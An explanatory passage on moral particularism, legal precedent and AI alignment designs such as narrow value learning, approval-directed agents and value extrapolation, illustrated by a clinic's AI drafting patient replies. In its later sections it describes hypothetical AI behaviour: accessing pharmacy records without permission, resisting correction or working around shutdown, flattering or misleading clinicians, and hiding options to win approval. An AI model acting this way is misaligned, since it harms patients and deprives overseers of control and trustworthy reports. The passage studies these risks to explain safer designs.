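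Generalists answer that such reversals can follow a pattern. When particularists point out that pleasure at a hanging makes an act worse, Hooker suggests dividing pleasure into kinds, so that sadistic pleasure always counts against an act and other pleasure always counts in favour. The clinic could likewise say that reassurance counts in a reply's favour whenever the facts support it. Hooker defends a form of generalism that goes back to W. D. Ross, on which a few considerations, such as promises, harm and justice, always count the same way but none always outweighs the others. Someone who accepts this view still needs to examine each case closely, because the list doesn't settle what to do when the considerations conflict. So a generalist like Hooker would doubt as much as Dancy that the clinic could write down a formula for acceptable replies.

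Both sides can accept that a correct value function exists. Most philosophers accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A list that paired a full description of every possible case with the right verdict would therefore be a true generalisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides refuse to call such a list a moral principle, because it is enormously long, contains irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Such a list is close to the reward function that Leike and colleagues said exists almost trivially. For the clinic, it matters whether the verdicts follow a pattern simple enough for a person or a machine to learn.

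The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that case judgments depend on general principles, because people couldn't judge new cases reliably unless a limited number of considerations behaved in regular ways. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that moral skill may well fail in completely new circumstances. Whoever is right about people, most methods for extending clinicians' verdicts to unread drafts depend on some such regularity. If any detail could reverse a verdict, as the most radical particularism holds, the clinic could still estimate its average error rate from a random sample, but 300 judged drafts wouldn't help it tell which of the other 9,700 were bad. The success of direct inference is therefore poor evidence for that view, since direct inference wouldn't work if the view were true.

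Hooker's main objection is practical. In his example, a farmer must decide whether to help a stranger, Patty, with her harvest in return for her promise to help with the farmer's own next month. Without her help, the farmer will go bankrupt. Neither a court nor concern for her reputation will make Patty keep her word, and the farmer knows only that she lives consistently by particularism. When the month is up, Patty may decide that her promise gives her no reason to help. She can't say in advance what would lead her to decide that, because she thinks any fact might.

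If Gerry, a generalist of Ross's kind, offers the same deal, the farmer should accept. Gerry would break the promise to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, and the farmer can't tell exactly how great the danger would have to be, only that a one-in-a-million risk wouldn't be enough and a one-in-two risk would. But Gerry will always give the promise some weight, and only a few kinds of fact could outweigh it. Hooker concludes that if two moral views are otherwise equally plausible, the one that lets strangers trust each other has a strong advantage. This alone doesn't show that particularism is false, because someone who thought promises could never be broken would be even more predictable than Gerry, and Hooker thinks that view is mistaken.

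A particularist could point out that both farmers rely on someone's judgment, but Hooker has already allowed for this, since Gerry's judgment works within limits that the other farmer can know. A better reply is that people seldom have to trust a stranger on the strength of a theory. Hooker admits to having particularist friends whose promises are perfectly reliable, and suspects that they don't really live by their theory. The clinic can read a random 300 of its overseer's verdicts and find out how often they are wrong, without settling what the overseer really believes. This record is good evidence about ordinary messages but poor evidence about the first message of a new kind, so the farmer's worry about Patty would return there.

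Principles can also allow exceptions. *Moral Principles as Generics* compares "lying is wrong" to *generics*, generalisations that can be true despite exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "tigers have stripes" as an example, and notes that some generics tolerate more exceptions than others. "Mosquitos carry West Nile virus" tolerates far more than "mosquitos have wings". A clinic could tell its patients that the AI doesn't advise changing a dose without a clinician's approval, and nearly always keep to that, without claiming to have foreseen every emergency.

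Hooker's objection does not favor a learned value function. Gerry is predictable because other people know which considerations matter to him and roughly what could override them. A reward model can score any message, but nobody can read a short list of considerations from its weights, and a change of tone or length may change its score. A patient trying to predict how the clinic will treat a request would find the model much more like Patty than like Gerry.

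### How courts keep separate verdicts consistent

Courts have to keep the decisions of many judges predictable without a complete theory of justice. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), compares courts' methods with those of AI alignment. In a simplified picture, a judge starts from the written law, looks for a pattern in how earlier courts applied it, and extends that pattern to the new case. The judge then gives reasons, which later judges can use. Later judges can treat an earlier decision as a rule or as an example, and the two uses are hard to distinguish.

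Precedent can do this job only because it sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. Lower courts follow higher ones, and courts mostly follow their own past decisions, though they can overrule them. The clinic could adopt a similar system. Suppose that in March a clinician rejects a draft that tells a patient to take two blood-pressure tablets after missing one, and records that a double dose could make the patient faint. If a similar draft comes up in July, another clinician has to reject it too or name a relevant difference, such as a medicine that is harmless at a double dose. A senior panel can overrule the March decision for everyone. This system would also reduce the unequal treatment that batch-dependent labels can cause.

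The recorded reason keeps verdicts consistent and also helps explain them. Thagard argues that people want understanding from their inferences as well as reliability. A patient whose request the clinic refuses can reasonably ask why, and being told only that the message resembled others the clinic refused explains little.

But precedent also spreads mistakes. Suppose 5% of clinicians' verdicts are wrong and 100 patients ask much the same question. If clinicians judge each draft independently, about five patients get a wrong decision. If the first verdict binds the rest, there is a 5% chance that all 100 do. The average is five either way, but a wrong first verdict leads to twenty times that many wrong decisions. However, a mistake that affects 100 people is easier to notice, and the panel can correct it in one go.

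Precedents don't settle every case. In *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, a 1982 case in Britain's highest court, a mother sued for the psychiatric harm she suffered on seeing her injured family in hospital about two hours after a road accident. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at or near the scene. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case to show that several incompatible readings can all fit the precedents. Caputo explains that a judge must then choose on grounds such as justice, policy or principle, and that values matter more the less a case resembles earlier ones. The case of the man with the wedding to attend may be much the same. If the clinic's earlier verdicts support both encouraging treatment and respecting refusals, someone has to decide which matters more for him.

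Even then, the judges don't all have to share a theory. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that judges can often agree on a result while disagreeing about the deeper reasons. Two of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study might both reject a reply that gives a suicidal patient no emergency number, one because it is unsafe and the other because the patient will feel abandoned. But such agreement isn't guaranteed, and the psychiatrists agreed least in their ratings on suicide and self-harm.

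### How far an AI can get with people's near-term goals

Sound and consistent verdicts wouldn't be enough if some of what matters to patients never came up in them. Christiano distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning by how much of people's values an AI has to learn. An ambitious learner would know what people want well enough to keep pursuing it if they all died tomorrow. It would have to settle questions that people are unsure about or answer inconsistently, such as how much of their own welfare they would give up for others. Christiano doubted that there is always a single fact about what a person wants in such cases, and thought it unclear how to find it even with unlimited computing power and perfect data on human behaviour.

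A narrow learner, which learns only the goals people are currently pursuing, might still correct mistakes that a patient would recognise as mistakes, but it wouldn't decide that the patient's deeper values call for a different life. Christiano gave three reasons to think narrow learning could take people further than it seems.

People have *instrumental goals*, things they want because these help with almost anything else. They want to stay in control of their AI systems, to have resources, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue goals like these and let the people who control the resources decide what they are ultimately for. It would need a robust idea of what control means, but it wouldn't need to answer questions that divide its users. It could also keep asking people what they want as circumstances changed, so it wouldn't have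 to extend old answers to a very different world.

The AI could also help people work out what they value. Suppose the clinic's staff spend a year debating when to advise patients to stop treatment. The AI could point out that they have misread a survival table or forgotten an objection they accepted earlier, even if it doesn't know the right answer to the debate. Both are mistakes by the staff's own near-term standards. The clinic could then adopt whatever the staff concluded. In principle, an AI could also act on its best estimate of what people would conclude after a much longer and better-informed discussion.

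Christiano's remaining argument was about *bootstrapping*, in which people use each generation of AI to help them oversee a more capable one. If assistants help people form and carry out very sophisticated plans, the assistants may only need to serve people's near-term goals. At the clinic, an AI might summarise a patient's chart so that a clinician can judge a harder draft in three minutes, and those judgments could help train an AI that summarises ten years of records.

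Christiano also saw why this might not be enough. A sufficiently clever AI could make much better long-term plans than a human would, and sooner or later people will want to use them. Suppose the best way to prevent strokes in the clinic's town over 20 years is to close half the consulting rooms and spend the money on something no doctor has thought of. An AI that only helps with goals the staff already have, and only corrects mistakes they would easily recognise, might never suggest it. If a rival hospital's AI makes such plans, the clinic will come under pressure to let its own AI do the same.

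### An AI that does what its overseer would approve

In 2014 Christiano proposed a design that is built on judgments of actions. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{overseer's rating of } a]$$

Suppose the patient who missed a tablet writes again, this time without naming the medicine. The AI can guess the medicine and answer, ask which one it is, or search the patient's pharmacy records without permission. It predicts that the overseer would rate these actions 4, 9 and 1 out of 10, so it asks. An AI whose goal was to prevent as many strokes as possible might well search the records if it expected the information to save lives. In the approval-directed design, results affect the AI's choice only to the extent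 that the overseer would foresee them and care about them.

The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the AI can learn to predict ratings from a sample. This relies on the same random checks and error rates that the clinic already uses for drafts. An AI that proposes drafts for a clinician to accept is already close to this design. The approval-directed agent extends the same test to everything the AI does, including what it looks up and whether it lets someone switch it off.

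An approval-directed AI may be easier to correct when its design contains a mistake. An AI with a slightly wrong long-term goal has a reason to stop people from correcting it, since the correction would make that goal harder to achieve. An approval-directed AI will accept the correction if the overseer would approve of accepting it, and most overseers would. A flaw in its predictions may lead it to take some actions that the clinician dislikes, but it has no long-term goal to protect. This advantage depends on rating each action separately. If the clinic trained the AI to maximise its total approval over the coming year, flattering or misleading the clinicians now could help it gain more approval later.

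The AI loses the use of plans that its overseer can't appreciate. For example, a beginner rating a strong chess player's moves would mark down a queen sacrifice that wins the game ten moves later. The AI could explain its plan, as in bootstrapping, but an explanation can also make a bad plan look good, as AI explanations did for wrong answers in Irons and colleagues' experiment.

### Harm that nobody sees in a single case

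Some harm is visible only across many decisions. Suppose the AI offers appointments to 400 of 1,000 patients who write fluent English and to 300 of 1,000 who don't, although the two groups are equally ill. A clinician could approve all 2,000 replies, because the borderline ones could reasonably go either way. Yet if the AI treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries. Case-by-case review also misses the gradual deterioration that retraining can cause.

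The clinic can have a panel judge the comparison as a case of its own, but somebody has to think of making the comparison first. A reward model that scores one reply at a time has the same limitation. A value function that scored whole outcomes would avoid it, because it would already account for fairness between patients, but nobody knows how to do this ambitious kind of value learning.

A narrow learner might also pick up goals that are harmless in a person but dangerous in a powerful AI. Clinicians like to have an empty inbox by evening. An AI that adopted this as its own goal and pursued it hard might discourage patients from writing, or work around a shutdown that would leave messages unanswered. Christiano's argument about instrumental goals works only if the AI learns people's wish to stay in control at least as firmly as it learns what they want done. The danger is greater for an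 AI that maximises a learned value function over long-term outcomes, since almost any such goal gives it some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Approval-direction reduces the danger if the AI actually chooses by predicted approval and the overseer would understand what each action was for.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has argued that human feedback works best when the AI is already well aligned. Clinicians mostly judge what the AI shows them. If a short break from chemotherapy would let the man enjoy the wedding at little risk, a well-aligned AI would mention it. An AI that had merely learned to win approval might leave it out, and the clinician could approve the draft without thinking of a break. Feedback would then be least reliable when the clinic most needed it. Random checks help only if the people doing them look beyond what the AI shows them.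 A value function learned from human feedback has the same problem, because it learns from the same clinicians' verdicts.

Armstrong's preferred answer is *value extrapolation*, which means working out how the values people express in familiar situations should carry over to unfamiliar ones. Armstrong considers it necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. Behind it is an old worry that new cases may differ from past ones. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz that past cases could reveal the chances of future ones, such as the chance that a young person will outlive an old one. Leibniz was sceptical and answered that "New diseases attack mankind", which Shafer quotes against the assumption of exchangeability. People's values may also need extending when medicine offers them choices that nobody has had before.

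Rohin Shah, who has written at length about value learning, thinks that continuing feedback removes much of the need to get values right in advance. Shah gives the example of programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. This is possible in principle, if the programmer can predict every gust of wind and every other driver, but nobody would attempt it. A car that steered a tenth of a degree off course would miss by about a kilometre after 600 kilometres. If it corrected itself every 100 metres, it would never be more than about 17 centimetres out. On this view, specifying a value function once and letting an AI maximise it is like driving without sensors, while judging cases along the way allows errors to be corrected as they arise.

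The comparison with steering a car seems right for errors that people can see and correct in time. It doesn't answer Armstrong's worry about a car that can influence its own sensors. It also doesn't favour case judgments over every learned function, since a clinic that keeps retraining its reward model on new verdicts is also correcting errors as it goes.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, has explored another way to reduce extrapolation: making the AI conservative. When a plan lies outside what the AI's learned concepts clearly cover, and extending those concepts in different ways gives different answers about whether the plan is good, the AI drops the plan or asks someone. If "respecting the patient's wishes" could mean either of two things for a patient who has just become delirious, the AI doesn't pick one. Developers can apply the same safeguard to a learned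 value function, for instance by training several versions and having the AI act only where they agree.

A conservative AI forgoes more as it becomes more capable, because plans better than any human's are also likely to be unfamiliar. Conservatism also works only if the AI can detect when its concepts no longer apply, which the agent in CoinRun couldn't do reliably.

Both replies also leave the new question to people, who may answer it badly. If a clinic had fitted a value function to its doctors' verdicts in 1961 and trusted it from then on, its AI would still be hiding cancer diagnoses. If the clinic had kept asking its doctors instead, the AI would have hidden diagnoses at first and stopped as the doctors changed their minds, but it would also have followed them if they had changed for the worse. Successful value extrapolation might have done better than either approach, by showing the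 doctors in 1961 that their own respect for patients already counted against the practice, but nobody has a reliable method for doing that.
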